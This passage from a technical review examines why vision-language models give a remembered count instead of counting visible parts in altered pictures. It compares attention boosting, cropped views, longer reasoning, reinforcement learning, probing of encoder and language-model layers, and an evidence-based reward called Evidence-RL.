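Veikherman and colleagues similarly boosted attention to the object in questions about colour, material and shape. This corrected 25.2% of the errors for which their probes had found evidence and 12% of the others, which suggests that the probes detect something the model can use. Still, the boost failed to correct about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence.

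Sun and colleagues also gave models cropped or enlarged views of the altered part, but this did not help with counting either. Across all five areas, an enlarged view improved Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points and a cropped one improved GPT-5's by 4.5, but most of the open models gained nothing or got worse. For counting, even the better type of view lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points. A close-up makes a leg easier to see, but the model still has to count the legs and give that count instead of the usual number.

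Longer reasoning also has limits. In Vo and colleagues' tests, accuracy on a subset of questions rose to about 40% as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then declined. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that extra reasoning reduces accuracy, since models may reason longest on the hardest questions.

### Training models to use the evidence

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely, produced a much larger gain. Zhou and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on ordinary and altered pictures, giving most of the reward for correct answers. Accuracy on the altered pictures they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. They then copied groups of trained layers into the original model. Copying only the middle layers raised accuracy to 24.3%, and accuracy improved most when they extended the copied section to include the last 14 to 20 layers.

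Since the training changed only the language model, the unchanged encoder must already have supplied enough information to tell many altered pictures from ordinary ones. This is evidence against a complete content shift in the encoder. The improvement does not show that the trained model counts legs, because the training pictures came from the same collection as the test pictures, and the model may have learned to recognise particular pictures or signs of editing. Training also taught it to describe the relevant visual details before answering, which may account for some of the gain. Testing it on new subjects with different numbers of extra parts would show how much it had learned about counting.

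In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026; a different Zhang) rewarded a model for success in four simulated environments rather than for answering questions about pictures. In one environment, the model had to cross a grid without falling into holes. This training also improved its answers to simple visual questions, by up to about 11 points. Training on demonstrations of successful play did not improve them.

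With training, probes for the number of holes stayed between 65.6% and 68.9% accurate on the vision encoder's output, while their accuracy in a middle layer of the language model rose from 80.6% to 93.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training improved the use of visual information rather than perception. But the encoder probes must have missed some of the information the encoder supplied, because probes of the language model's layers were more accurate even before training, and those layers could get information about the picture only from the encoder. The encoder probes' flat accuracy is therefore compatible with an unchanged encoder, but the encoder could also have changed in ways they didn't detect.

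Attention to image tokens rose only slightly during training, from 0.340 to 0.358 of the average for all tokens. Boosting the untrained model's attention to the image by a fixed amount reproduced part of the improvement, so attention contributed to it. The pictures of holes did not contradict any well-known number, so this study tests the general use of visual evidence rather than the ability to overcome a prior.

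Ordinary training may do little to make models use visual detail, because they can often answer correctly without it. Zhou and colleagues blurred the pictures in twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. Depending on the model, 28.7% to 48.1% of answers stayed the same at every step, and these answers were about as accurate as the models' answers to the original pictures. Some of the unchanged answers may reflect sensible behaviour, since a model that answers "no" whenever it cannot detect an object will stay correct under any blur if the object was never there.

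*Evidence-RL* (2026) describes a reward designed to discourage answers that do not depend on the relevant detail. During training, the method replaces the image tokens for a region that probably contains the evidence with an average of neighbouring tokens, then measures

drop = log P(answer | full image) − log P(answer | image without the region)

If the probability of "three" falls from 0.6 to 0.2, its log-probability drops by ln 3, or about 1.10. The method compares this drop with those for other regions of similar size, and a correct answer receives a larger reward if it depends mainly on the relevant region. If a model answered from memory, the drop would be small for every region and the reward would be smaller.

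This training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on nine benchmarks from 61.2% to 67.1%. On CountBench, a counting test, its score rose from 81.8% to 88.9%, but a rival method that only compares the original image with a corrupted one reached 90.9%. On FREAK, a test of fine visual detail, its score rose from 12.2% to 26.4%, while a method that rewards the quality of the written reasoning reached 24.2%. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve how models use images, but these comparisons give little reason to credit the test of individual regions with most of the gain in counting. If the main problem is that models give a remembered number instead of counting the visible parts, *Evidence-RL* should help more than its rivals on altered pictures like the three-legged birds, where the remembered number is always wrong.
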